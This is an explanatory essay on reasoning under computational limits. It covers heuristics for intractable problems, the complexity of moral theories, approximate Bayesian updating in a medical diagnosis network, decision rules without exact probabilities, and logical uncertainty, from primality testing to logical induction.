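Faster computers weaken only the argument that simple rules save computation, and more data weaken only the argument that they predict more accurately. The accuracy argument also fails when there is nothing to predict. If the loader knows every box's weight and value, finding the best load requires only calculation, and a simple packing rule can at most match it. So the evidence from cities and heart attacks supports using simple rules under uncertainty, but it doesn't show that they do well on intractable problems whose facts are all known.

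### Does a heuristic answer the original question?

Some cognitive scientists describe a mental ability as solving an intractable problem and then say that people solve it with a heuristic. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) argues that these two claims contradict each other.

Let f be the function that gives the right answer for every input, and f_H the function that the heuristic H computes. If f is NP-hard and H is fast, then f_H must differ from f on some inputs, unless P = NP. In the ten-item problem, a psychologist who thinks people find the best set should predict a value of 375. If the psychologist adds that people pack greedily, the prediction is 322. No experiment could confirm both predictions, and the greedy method can't explain how anyone finds the set worth 375, because it produces a set worth 322.

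The heuristic must fail on infinitely many inputs, even if it succeeded on every input researchers tried. If it failed on only finitely many, someone could store the right answers to those inputs in a table and use the heuristic for the rest, which would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. This doesn't show that failures are common. There are infinitely many square numbers, but only one in a thousand of the numbers up to a million is a square.

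A defender could say that the heuristic is right on all the inputs people actually meet. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that this may be true, but the psychologist then has to say which inputs those are. Once the theory covers only those inputs, the heuristic solves an easier problem exactly.

Combining several fast heuristics doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Even if at least one of them were right on each input, you would still need a fast way to tell which one. For loads, you can add up the values and keep the most valuable load. So if a fixed set of fast heuristics always included the best load, you could always find it quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

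The hardest reply to assess is that a heuristic's answer may always be close to the right one. Van Rooij and colleagues count two answers as close if a fixed number of changes turns one into the other. Suppose a fast method always came within three changes of the best load of 100 boxes. Only 166,751 loads are within three changes of any given load, so you could check them all and keep the best. In general, this would solve the knapsack problem in polynomial time, so no fast method can guarantee such closeness unless P = NP. But a fast method can guarantee a load worth within 1% of the best, as the rounding method for knapsack does. Their conclusion that intractable functions have no fast approximation therefore holds for closeness in an answer's contents, but not always for closeness in its value.

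This argument is a bigger problem for the psychologist than for the loader, who wants a valuable load and doesn't need to claim that it is the best. Still, the loader has used the heuristic to answer an easier question than the original one, and doesn't know whether a particular box belongs to the best load. That matters if something depends on it.

Van Rooij and colleagues recommend that psychologists change their account of which problem people solve, and then prove that the new problem is tractable. Settling for "good enough" isn't a proof. In the three-statement formulas described earlier, 7/8 of the clauses is an easy target, but someone who wants all of them true is back with satisfiability. Accepting a high risk of error may not help either. If a fast method had at least a 51% chance of being right about any formula, you could run it tens of thousands of times and take the majority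 answer. (Van Rooij and colleagues ask only for a chance above 50%, which is too weak. You can beat a coin on every formula by trying one random assignment and, if it fails, guessing with a minute bias towards "no", but the advantage is far too small to use.)

Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, extend the dispute to how people come to have suitable heuristics. They argue that fitting a set of heuristics to an environment is itself intractable, whether natural selection or learning does the fitting, and even if the set only has to be adequate rather than the best. If so, ecological rationality has only moved the intractable problem to the earlier process of acquiring the heuristics.

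A hardness result of this kind doesn't rule out environments where fitting a heuristic is easy. Nine cues can be ordered in 362,880 ways, for example, but anyone who knows the cities' populations can rank the cues by validity with about 30,600 checks, one for each cue and pair of cities. People could also have acquired good heuristics by luck, since intractability rules out only a reliable method of finding them. These replies are persuasive for small, familiar tasks, but less so for the general claim that people have a suitable heuristic for whatever they face. That claim requires evidence that real environments have the structure that makes fitting easy.

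### Moral theories that are hard to follow

Mill was defending one moral theory against the charge that nobody could follow it in time. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examines three kinds of moral theory, partly to find out which moral machines are possible. A self-driving ambulance, for instance, would have to make good decisions quickly.

A consequentialist judges actions by their outcomes, and outcomes depend on how actions combine. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar. You can taste each ingredient to see whether you like it, but sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may be delicious separately and disgusting together. To find the best salad you may have to consider every combination, and thirty ingredients make more than a billion. Good deeds can interfere with each other too, as when two donors pay for the same well. A consequentialist also has to work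 out what causes what in a changing world that they can only partly see. Stenseke finds intractable problems in each of these tasks.

Following rules can also be hard, although you can usually tell whether you are lying without a forecast. Rules can be general, they can interact, and it can be hard to say what their terms cover. Suppose someone has made dozens of promises of the form "I'll help you on Friday, Saturday or Sunday", and certain pairs of promises can't be kept on the same day. Deciding whether all of them can be kept is, in general, an NP-complete problem. If the rules use the full logic of "all" and "some", no procedure can always determine what follows from them. Stenseke adds that it is difficult to anticipate what other people will do.

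A person who tries to become virtuous through experience needs enough examples to learn from. If situations differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million kinds. A learner who assumes nothing about how these kinds resemble each other learns nothing about one kind from the others.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but much of the argument concerns worst cases and depends on P and NP being different. It therefore doesn't show how often an imperfect machine with good heuristics would go wrong. He accepts a trade-off between the ideal and the feasible, and sees advantages in combining rules with attention to outcomes. He also advances a *Moral Tractability Thesis*, which brings limits on computation into the study of human morality. Such limits could constrain which problems we can reasonably expect a theory's followers to solve. As with loading the van,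 this would affect what we blame people for, but not which action is best.

### Signs that a heuristic no longer fits

Falling accuracy is the plainest sign that a rule of thumb has stopped working, if you keep a record. A cue with a validity of 87% should be right about 17 times in 20. If it was right only 11 times in the last 20, either the environment has changed or you have had very bad luck, since a score that low would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 sets of 20. When you pack a van, you get no such feedback, because nobody finds out what the best load was. But you can compare each load with the upper bound from the relaxed problem, in which boxes can be cut up. If your loads used to come within 3% of that bound and now fall 15% short, another method is worth trying.

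A rule of thumb can ignore something important that you know. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing the player you have heard of predicted the winner in about 70% of Wimbledon matches, but sticking to that rule would be foolish after seeing the player injured on court. The Encyclopedia objects that constantly watching for such exceptions could use up the effort the rule saves. A short list of exceptions, such as injury, is quick to check but will miss any that nobody thought of.

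A rule may also have worked because of the order of its cases. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tried a variant of take-the-best that starts with whichever cue settled the previous question. At first it beat all its rivals by about 10 percentage points. They then noticed they had presented the cities in order, starting with the largest paired with each of the others, so the last successful cue was likely to work again. When they shuffled the pairs, the variant did slightly worse than take-the-best. Anyone with past cases on file can shuffle them and run the same check.

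If the first option passes every time in satisficing, that suggests the acceptance level is too low. If local search gives very different results from different starting points, that suggests it keeps getting stuck, though similar results don't prove that it has found the best answer. People who can observe a rule can also exploit it. If a buyer always accepts the first quote under £500, suppliers will learn to quote £499.

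## Updating beliefs when exact updating is out of reach

Take-the-best settles a question on one cue and ignores the rest. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, is an exact rule for using all the evidence, and with one unknown it takes seconds to apply. Suppose one patient in five has a certain illness, and a test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. Out of 100 patients, 18 are ill and test positive, and 8 are healthy and test positive. Someone with a positive result is therefore ill with probability 18/26, or 69%.

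In general, the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(e | h′),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that might be true. The test example has two hypotheses, ill and healthy. But if the unknowns are n linked yes-or-no facts, each hypothesis is a complete combination of them, and the sum has 2^n terms.

### Six hundred diseases

A medical database called Quick Medical Reference links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. A patient can have several diseases at once, so there are 2^600 possible combinations, or about 4 × 10^180. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011) compares ways of updating on this database.

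Some evidence takes little computation to use. In one model of diagnosis, each disease the patient has may cause a finding, independently of the others. A finding is absent only if all of those diseases fail to cause it, so the probability of its absence is a product with one factor per disease. A doctor who learns that a finding is absent can therefore update the probability of each disease separately.

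When a finding is present, the probabilities of the diseases that could cause it depend on each other. Suppose flu and bronchitis each affect 10% of patients, independently. Each causes a cough 80% of the time, and nothing else causes a cough. If the patient coughs, each disease has a probability of 53%. If the doctor then learns that the patient has bronchitis, the probability of flu drops to 12%, because bronchitis already explains the cough.

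The probability that a finding is present is 1 minus a product, and multiplying out k such expressions gives 2^k terms. The best exact method for this network could therefore handle only about 20 present findings, which produce about a million terms. Jaakkola and Jordan's 48 test cases had a median of 36 present findings, and they estimated that exact updating would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of 1999, when the study first appeared. A machine a thousand times faster would still take 18 days. Pearl's method of conditioning, which fixes enough facts to break every loop, would take about 10^32 easy calculations in a typical case.

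### Is a rough answer easier?

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact updating in belief networks is NP-hard. A belief network can represent a logical formula, with a coin toss deciding whether each basic statement is true and one more node for whether the whole formula is true. The formula's probability of being true is above zero exactly when it is satisfiable, so computing that probability would solve the satisfiability problem, which is itself NP-hard.

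If there are 100 statements and only one assignment works, that probability is 2^−100, so zero would be an excellent estimate. Allowing a fixed error makes the problem easy when no evidence has been observed. You can simulate the network 10,000 times and count how often the event occurs, which usually gives its probability to within one percentage point.

But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate updating is NP-hard too. If a fast method could always estimate a probability, given some evidence, with an error below 0.5, you could use it to search for a working assignment. You would take as evidence that the formula is true, and estimate the probability that its first statement is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above zero, so some working assignment makes that statement true. If the estimate is below 0.5, some working assignment makes it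 false. You would fix the statement accordingly and move on to the next. After 100 estimates you would have a complete assignment, and if it didn't work, none would. So even guaranteeing an error below 0.5 is intractable, although answering "0.5" every time is never wrong by more than 0.5.

Jaakkola and Jordan reply that these two results don't make exact and approximate updating "equally hard". They point out that engineers have approximate methods that work well for many problems about fluids and solids that they can't solve exactly. Dagum and Horvitz also argue that worst-case hardness is no reason to stop looking for faster methods, because some of the complexity in a given network may be removable. Both replies are reasonable, but researchers still have to test how well an approximation works on each kind of network.

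### Choosing an action without the probability

A doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient doesn't need an exact probability. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

| | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 |
| Don't treat | 2 | 9 |

Treating is better when the probability of illness is above 3/11, or about 27%, so the doctor only needs to know whether the patient's probability is above or below that threshold. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, the economist Liu (2026) asks whether needing only this comparison makes the problem tractable.

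In Liu's model, the doctor knows the program that produces a test result from the patient's true state and a string of random bits. Running the program is easy, but to work out how likely a particular result is for an ill patient, the doctor has to count the strings that produce it, and there may be exponentially many. Similarly, an investor may understand how a firm's accounting and auditing lead to its published figures without knowing how probable those figures would be if the firm were in trouble.

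Liu proves that a fast rule can choose the best action after every result of every such program if and only if one action is best in every state. The proof assumes that P differs from PP, a class that includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. PP contains all of NP, so this assumption is weaker than P ≠ NP. In the example, treating is best for the ill and not treating is best for the healthy, so no fast rule is always right. The proof constructs a test with a result that puts the probability of illness above 27% if most assignments make the formula true, and below 27% otherwise.

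Near that line the two actions pay almost the same, so the doctor might settle for a guaranteed share of the best expected payoff after every result. Always treating earns 10 out of 10 if the result proves illness and 6 out of 9 if it proves health, so it guarantees two-thirds. Never treating guarantees only 2/10. In general, the best guarantee from a fixed action is

γ = max over actions a of [ min over states s of u(a, s) / M(s) ],

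where u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, and M(s) is the highest payoff available in that state. Liu proves that unless P = NP, no fast deterministic rule can guarantee more than γ. In this example, then, a rule that looks at the test result can't guarantee even slightly more than two-thirds.

To see why, suppose a fast rule guaranteed more, and you want to know whether a formula with 100 statements is satisfiable. Let T be the formula with its first statement set to true, and F the formula with that statement set to false. Suppose also that an ill patient tests positive if a random assignment makes T true, and a healthy patient tests positive if a random assignment makes F true. You then apply the rule to a positive result.

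If the answer is to treat, a positive result can't prove that the patient is healthy, because treating would then earn only two-thirds of the best payoff. So F can't be the only satisfiable formula of the two, and you can discard it. If the answer is not to treat, you can discard T in the same way. You then split the remaining formula on its next statement and repeat. After 100 rounds you have only one assignment left to check, so you have solved an NP-complete problem quickly. The test has only two possible results, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many results.

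Randomising the decision helps a little. If the doctor treats with probability 12/17, the expected payoff is at least 13/17 (about 76%) of the best possible, whether the patient is ill or healthy. Guaranteeing a larger fraction is intractable under a similar assumption about randomised methods.

The percentages depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 90 to every payoff changes no decision, but always treating then guarantees 96/99, or 97%. Counting points is more informative. Always treating loses at most 3 points, which happens when the patient is certainly healthy. By the argument with T and F, no fast deterministic rule can guarantee a smaller loss.

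### When good results on average are enough

A doctor who sees thousands of patients may care about the average payoff rather than every possible result. If one in five is ill, never treating earns an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6. A doctor who always knew which patients were ill would average 9.2, so never treating guarantees about 83% of the best average, however informative the test is.

Under a stronger assumption, Liu proves that no fast rule can guarantee a higher share for every test. The assumption is that no fast method, even a randomised one, can always distinguish two programs with very similar random outputs from two with very different ones. Several cryptographic systems rely on the hardness of such problems. Suppose a test runs one program for ill patients and the other for healthy patients. Its result identifies the ill patients almost perfectly if the programs' outputs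 are very different, but is almost useless if they are very similar. The average payoff of a fast rule that guaranteed more than 83% could therefore be used to distinguish the two kinds of pair, which would contradict the assumption.

This proof uses tests with an enormous number of possible results. When there are few, the doctor can run the test program N times for an ill patient and N times for a healthy one, count how often each result comes up, and use the counts in place of the true probabilities. To reach a share c of the best average payoff with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for N to be about

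(K + log(1/δ)) / (1 − c)^2

times a constant, where K is the number of possible results. With ten possible results, Liu's full formula gives about 10,000 runs per state for 95% of the best average with 95% confidence. If the test consists of 40 yes-or-no readings, there are about 10^12 possible results, and the formula gives about 7 × 10^14 runs.

Sampling works in the first of these cases because mistakes about rare results hardly affect the average. A result that occurs once in a million tests will probably not appear in 10,000 runs, so the doctor will have no counts to use when a patient gets it. That patient would need the guarantee for every result, which is intractable to provide.

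These theorems concern the worst test anyone could design. Laboratories don't build tests around logical formulas, and if a test comes with known error rates, as in the opening example, Bayes' rule is easy to apply. The theorems may matter more when someone wants a signal to be hard to interpret, as when a firm's accounts follow the rules but conceal its losses. Liu raises this possibility but doesn't show that a firm could hide losses just by describing the same process in a more complicated way. The paper is a preprint from August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proofs.

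### How many samples are enough?

People can sometimes decide well with very few samples. Suppose option A has a 70% chance of being right and option B has a 30% chance. Someone draws answers at random with those probabilities and chooses the majority answer. With one draw, they choose correctly 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Three draws raise this to 61% and five to 63%, while the maximum possible is 70%.

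The psychologist Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that when sampling takes time, drawing one sample or a few can be the best policy over many decisions. If a draw takes as long as carrying out the decision, someone who draws once makes twice as many decisions an hour as someone who draws three times, and gets nearly twice as many right. But if each draw takes only 1% of the time needed to act, five draws give more correct decisions an hour than one. For a single high-stakes decision, extra draws may be worthwhile even if they are slow.

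The argument also assumes that you can draw from the right distribution. That may be the intractable part, since a single draw from the assignments that make a formula true would show that the formula is satisfiable. Jaakkola and Jordan had this difficulty with the medical network. Their sampling method simulated patients and gave more weight to those likely to have the observed findings. After 400,000 simulated patients, two runs often gave very different probabilities for the same disease. In half of the 48 cases, at least one run's estimate of the findings' probability fell outside limits the researchers had calculated by another method.

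### Fitting a simpler distribution

Jaakkola and Jordan's method replaces the true distribution with one that is easier to calculate. For findings that are present, they substituted a simpler expression that is never smaller than the exact one and has one factor per disease. Each substitute contains an adjustable number, which they chose to minimize the total overestimate. They kept the exact expression for the findings where the substitute would have added the most error.

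Four of the test cases had few enough present findings to solve exactly, which took 27 seconds on average. The approximation took 0.11 seconds when it treated eight findings exactly. To include the 20 most probable diseases, a doctor would have had to read down to number 23 on the approximation's list. In 24 harder cases, the doctor would have had to read down to about number 30 with the approximation, compared with number 70 with sampling, even though sampling was given about 30 times as long to run.

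The comparison on the harder cases is less reliable because nobody could calculate the right answers. The researchers used long sampling runs instead, and kept only the cases where the runs agreed with limits from their own method. They also calculated guaranteed upper and lower limits for each disease. Across all 48 cases, these guaranteed limits were tight for about a third of the diseases and useless for nearly half, partly because of rounding errors in the exact part of the calculation.

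A simpler distribution can also match the probability of each event and still be wrong about combinations of events. In the cough example, flu and bronchitis each have a probability of 53%. If the fitted distribution treats them as independent, it gives a 22% chance that the patient has neither, even though nothing else in the example causes a cough. It also gives a 28% chance that the patient has both, when the true figure is about 6%. A doctor choosing between a drug for one disease and a combined treatment would be relying on the wrong probabilities.

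### Learning the answers in advance

If the same kind of question will come up many times, you can do most of the computation beforehand. You simulate many patients, record each one's true state and test result, and train a program to predict the state from the result. Liu cites work that does this with neural networks and other learning methods. Each new case then takes very little computation.

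The trained program is reliable only for cases like those in its training. Suppose it was trained on data from a clinic where one patient in five is ill, and learned that a positive result means a 69% chance of illness. In a screening programme where only 1% of people are ill, the same result means a chance of about 8%. With the payoffs above, the doctor should treat in the clinic but not in the screening programme. The program will also do badly on results that were too rare to appear in its training. The person using it may not notice either problem, because the program answers these cases as quickly as any other.

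### Following only some of the links

People may not pass evidence along every link in a network, even a tree-like one, where exact updating is quick. *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) models someone who considers the unknown facts one at a time but follows only some of the paths that lead to each.

One of their examples is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the other bidder's bid. Each of two bidders has a private estimate, and the object is worth the sum of the two estimates. The links are

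your estimate → your bid → who wins ← other bid ← other estimate.

Bidders should work out what winning would imply before they bid. If a bidder wins, the other bid was lower, so the other estimate was probably low too. A bidder who reasons only from what they already know, without supposing that they have won, will miss this.

Suppose estimates are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the other bidder bids twice their estimate. Your estimate is 40. If you ignore what winning implies, you expect the other estimate to be 50 and the object to be worth 40 + 50 = 90, so you bid 90. But you win only when the other estimate is below 45, and the object is then worth 62.5 on average. If the other estimate is 44, you pay their bid of 88 for something worth 84. Economists call this mistake the *winner's curse*.

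If you can see the other bid, you need only one step to infer the other estimate, and the model predicts that you will get it right. In experiments, people do bid more sensibly in auctions where the price rises in the open. The model also explains why people might correctly judge how likely each of two diseases is, given a cough, but treat the diseases as unrelated. They would then make the same 22% mistake as the fitted distribution.

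Ellis and Spiegler also show that being able to follow more links doesn't always make beliefs more accurate. Suppose exercise burns off weight but also makes people eat more, and the two effects cancel. Someone who ignores exercise will then predict weight correctly, while someone who follows only the link through appetite will predict a gain.

The model is flexible about which links people follow, so it can fit many different mistakes, and most of the experiments it explains came before it. Researchers could still test its prediction that, if each fact in a chain causes the next, anyone who draws the right conclusion about a distant fact should also be right about the nearer ones.

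### Reacting less to the evidence

People can also save effort by changing their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths study this in *Computation-limited Bayesian updating* (*Psychological Review*, 2026). According to Liu's summary, they treat approximate updating as a trade-off between accuracy and the use of limited resources. Depending on how the model represents mental effort, the best policy may be to use a heuristic or to give new evidence less than its full weight.

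A common way to write the reduced weight is

P(h | e) ∝ P(h) × P(e | h)^β,

where β is between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule has β = 1, and someone with β = 0 ignores the evidence. You can derive the formula by charging the agent for how far its new beliefs diverge from its old ones. Doubling the charge from the level at which Bayes' rule is best gives β = 1/2.

With β = 1/2, the positive test in the opening example raises the probability of illness from 20% to 43% instead of 69%. The doctor would still treat, since both figures are above the 27% threshold for treatment. But suppose a weaker test is positive twice as often for the ill as for the healthy. After a positive result, Bayes' rule gives 33% and β = 1/2 gives 26%, so the doctor would wrongly decide not to treat. Reacting too little to evidence changes the decision only when Bayes' rule would have moved the probability just past the threshold.

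This can't be the whole explanation of how people update. Liu cites David Grether's 1980 experiments, in which people gave too little weight to how common something was to begin with, especially if they were inexperienced or had little incentive to be right. Someone who does this reacts too much to new evidence rather than too little.

### Noisy securities and a full backpack

All these methods are for learning facts from evidence, and Bossaerts and colleagues argue that they work much less well when the uncertainty comes from an unfinished calculation. They compare two tasks in which someone chooses three of ten securities, each paying $1 or nothing.

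In one task, chance determines which securities pay. In each of 30 periods, the buyer gets a signal about each security that is right 70% of the time. A positive signal multiplies the odds that the security will pay by 7/3, and a negative one multiplies them by 3/7. A security that will pay gets about 21 positive and 9 negative signals, which turn even odds into about 26,000 to 1. The majority signal is wrong less than 1% of the time. Because the securities are independent, the buyer can update the odds for each one separately instead of considering all 2^10 combinations of payoffs.

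The other task uses the securities for the ten-item knapsack problem, which pay only for items in the best set. The buyer fills the knapsack at random 30 times. After each attempt, the buyer counts a positive signal for every item in the most valuable set found so far. The belief about an item is the running average of its signals. After 30 attempts, these beliefs were still moving up and down, and it was unclear which securities would pay.

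If each of the 82 possible full knapsacks is equally likely on every attempt, the buyer has only a 31% chance of finding the best one in 30 attempts, and needs about 245 attempts for a 95% chance. Listing all 82 would be quicker and would guarantee finding it. Repeated signals about one security accumulate because each is separate evidence about the same fact. But a good set of items is weak evidence of which securities will pay, since it may share few items with the best set.

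Bossaerts and colleagues report that paid participants searching for the best knapsack began with something like the greedy method, and that many later changed their sets in ways that resembled *branch and bound*. That method divides the possibilities into groups and discards any group that can't contain the best set.

The comparison is a good argument against random search but a weaker one against Bayes' rule, because the running average doesn't use the true probability of seeing each set's value given which items are best. Bossaerts and colleagues defend the running average by saying that Savage's theory lets people start from any beliefs, including mistaken ones. They add that nobody could be expected to use the true probabilities, because working them out would require already knowing the best set.

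## Putting a probability on an answer you have not computed

Someone who trades the knapsack securities is betting on a settled fact, because the weights and values of the ten items already determine which of them belong to the best set. The same is true of a bet on a distant digit of π or on whether a large number is prime. But the trader still needs a degree of belief to decide what price to pay.

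*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the term *logical uncertainty* for doubt about what follows from things you already know. You can reduce this doubt by thinking, without observing anything new.

### Why standard probability leaves no room for doubt

In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose it is true. In standard logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain of B. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives B a probability of 0. So the theory never allows a probability of 10%, which most people would give if they hadn't computed the digit.

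Philosophers call this assumption *logical omniscience*, because it requires the agent to know every consequence of what it knows. Evidence can't make the agent uncertain about the digit either. Bayes' rule eliminates some possible states of the world and reweights the rest, but the digit is the same in all of them.

The best-known defence of the probability laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets they consider fair but that together guarantee them a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument in works published in the 1930s. In 1990 the philosopher Ellery Eells noted how demanding it is. If you think there is a 10% chance that the digit is a 7, you should be willing to sell, for 10p, a ticket that pays £1 if it is. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 will buy the ticket and make a certain profit of 90p, but this shows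 only that the bookmaker has done a calculation that you haven't.

### Relaxing the rules until a proof arrives

I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of consistency for limited reasoners. He later used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that changes through thought alone. For example, a chess player who gives White a 60% chance of winning might raise the figure to 80% after analysing the position for ten minutes, though no piece has moved.

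Such changes should not be predictable. If the player expects ten minutes of analysis to raise the estimate to about 80%, the player already has a reason to go above 60%.

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a person's beliefs need to be consistent only relative to what the person has worked out. Suppose a slow program will print a single number. Until you run it, you can give some probability to 0 and some to 1. Once you realise that it can't print both, the two probabilities must add up to at most 100%. Haim Gaifman's 2004 work on reasoning with limited resources also ties consistency to the deductions an agent can make. On this approach, someone who has had time to divide 91 only by 2, 3 and 5 can reasonably give it some chance of being prime, even though it equals 7 × 13.

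These proposals permit doubt, but they offer little help in choosing a number. A person can feel almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9 without breaking any rule they have noticed. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to proposals that only suspend the usual rule until someone proves the implication. A more useful idea, which they trace to Savage's 1967 article, is to believe a claim to the degree that similar claims turn out to be true. By that standard, the probability that a distant digit of π is a 7 should be about 10%.

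Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a person's belief in a general claim should approach certainty as they check more and more cases of it. One such claim is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can meet Gaifman's requirement and also reach logically consistent beliefs in the limit.

A conjecture can also pass many checks and still be false. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n greater than 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This holds for hundreds of millions of values of n before first failing at 906,150,257.

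### Testing whether a large number is prime

Sometimes an incomplete calculation gives evidence of known strength. Suppose a program picks a random odd number of 1,024 bits, or about 308 digits. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For numbers of this size, ln x is about 710. Leaving out the even numbers doubles the share of primes, so the number has about a 1 in 355 chance of being prime before anyone tests it.

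The *Miller–Rabin test* gives further evidence. To run one round on an odd number n:

1. Write n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd.
2. Pick a random base a between 1 and n − 1, and find the remainder when a^d is divided by n.
3. The number passes if the remainder is 1 or n − 1. Otherwise, square the remainder and divide by n again, up to s − 1 times. The number passes if n − 1 ever appears, and fails if it doesn't.

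A prime passes the Miller–Rabin test for every base, while a composite number, meaning a product of smaller numbers, passes for at most a quarter of them. For n = 91, n − 1 is 2 × 45, so the test raises the base to the power 45 and divides by 91, and 91 passes if the remainder is 1 or 90. With base 2, the remainder is 57, so 91 fails and must be composite, though the test has not found its factors. With base 10, the remainder is 90, so 91 passes, as it does for 18 of the 90 possible bases.

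Before the test, the odds that the number is prime are 1 to 354. A prime is at least four times as likely as a composite number to pass a round, so each pass multiplies the odds by at least 4. The rounds are independent because each uses a new random base.

| Rounds passed | Odds that the number is prime | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 354 | 0.3% |
| 1 | At least 1 to 89 | At least 1.1% |
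| 5 | At least 2.9 to 1 | At least 74% |
| 10 | At least 2,960 to 1 | At least 99.97% |
| 20 | At least 3 billion to 1 | At least 99.9999999% |

A composite number has less than a one in a million chance of passing all ten rounds. A number that passes can have a higher chance of being composite, because composites were 354 times as common as primes to begin with. From these figures alone, we can say only that this chance is at most about 1 in 2,960.

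The true chance is far smaller, because most composite numbers pass the test for far fewer than a quarter of the bases. Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved in 1993 that a randomly chosen odd 1,024-bit number that passes a single round has less than a one in a trillion chance of being composite.

The program chose the number at random and the tester chose the bases at random, but whether a particular number is prime is not random. The probabilities of 1 in 355 and one in a trillion both depend on the choice of number. The limit of one quarter depends only on the choice of bases, and it applies to every composite number.

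If an opponent chose the number, a composite's chance of passing each test is still at most one quarter, but you need a different starting probability. If you think the opponent would offer a prime only once in a million times, ten passes bring the odds that the number is prime to at least about even, and twenty bring them to at least a million to one. If the opponent can also predict the bases, the one-quarter limit fails. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89 but passes with base 2, so it would fool a tester who always used base 2, however many times they repeated the test.

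Halpern and Pass (2011) note in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* that a polynomial-time method can now determine with certainty whether a number is prime, so the question is no longer intractable. For many harder questions, nobody has a fast test with a known error rate, so the probability assigned to an answer has to come from another source.

### Doubt as ordinary probability over impossible states

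Halpern and Pass keep the standard laws of probability and add states, some of them "impossible", such as one in which a composite number counts as prime. An agent that can't tell whether the number is prime can then divide its belief between the two cases as if both were possible. The idea of using impossible states to describe limited reasoners comes from earlier work in logic by Jaakko Hintikka and Veikko Rantala.

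In their model the agent chooses an algorithm M to run. It can be unsure what M will output, how long M will take and whether the output will be right, even though mathematics settles all three. The expected utility of M is

Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, output of M, cost of M),

where the sum runs over every state s and input t. Someone who gives a program a two-thirds chance of finishing on time just assigns that probability to the states in which it does. Halpern and Pass apply the formula to a game in which the player guesses whether a number is prime or passes.

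This approach works for a single decision that someone has to make today. But the formula takes the probabilities as inputs, and it doesn't rule out an unreasonable belief about a digit of π. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern and Pass acknowledge that calculating the probabilities may itself take a lot of computation. Their model doesn't count this computation, or the computation needed to work out which algorithm is best.

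### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

*Logical induction* tries to define which probabilities are reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 75% must be willing to buy or sell the share at 75 cents.

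The market runs day by day while a *deductive process* slowly produces theorems. By day n, for example, it might have found every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to set good prices long before the proofs arrive.

Traders try to profit from bad prices. On day n, a trader sees all the prices so far and places orders to buy or sell, which it must work out in time polynomial in n. A trader with unlimited time could compute any digit of π and profit from a price of 10 cents, but that would not show that the price was unreasonable for someone who couldn't compute the digit.

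Many statements have no proof yet, so a trader's shares have no definite value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market by risking a limited sum for unlimited gain, meaning that these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

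For example, suppose a careless reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process produces a proof on day 10. The trader has risked at most $5 by then. After that, each share is worth $1 and still costs 50 cents, so the trader's profit grows forever.

A trader can also profit when no proof settles either of two statements. Suppose the theorems show that at least one of A and B is true, but not which. If a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 and must be worth at least $10 together. A reasoner who wants to avoid such losses therefore has to respect the logical links between statements, even when neither has been proved or disproved.

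Traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change. Without this rule, a statement such as "my price is below 50 cents" would make the market impossible to run. Below 50 cents the statement is true and everyone should buy, and at 50 cents or more it is false and everyone should sell. A trader who moves gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

This also makes it possible to construct a market that meets the criterion. For any one trader, an algorithm can find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" over time, and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has nothing to gain.

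### What the criterion guarantees

If the criterion holds, the price of every statement converges to a limit. Suppose a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents each time without risking more than 40 cents. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0.

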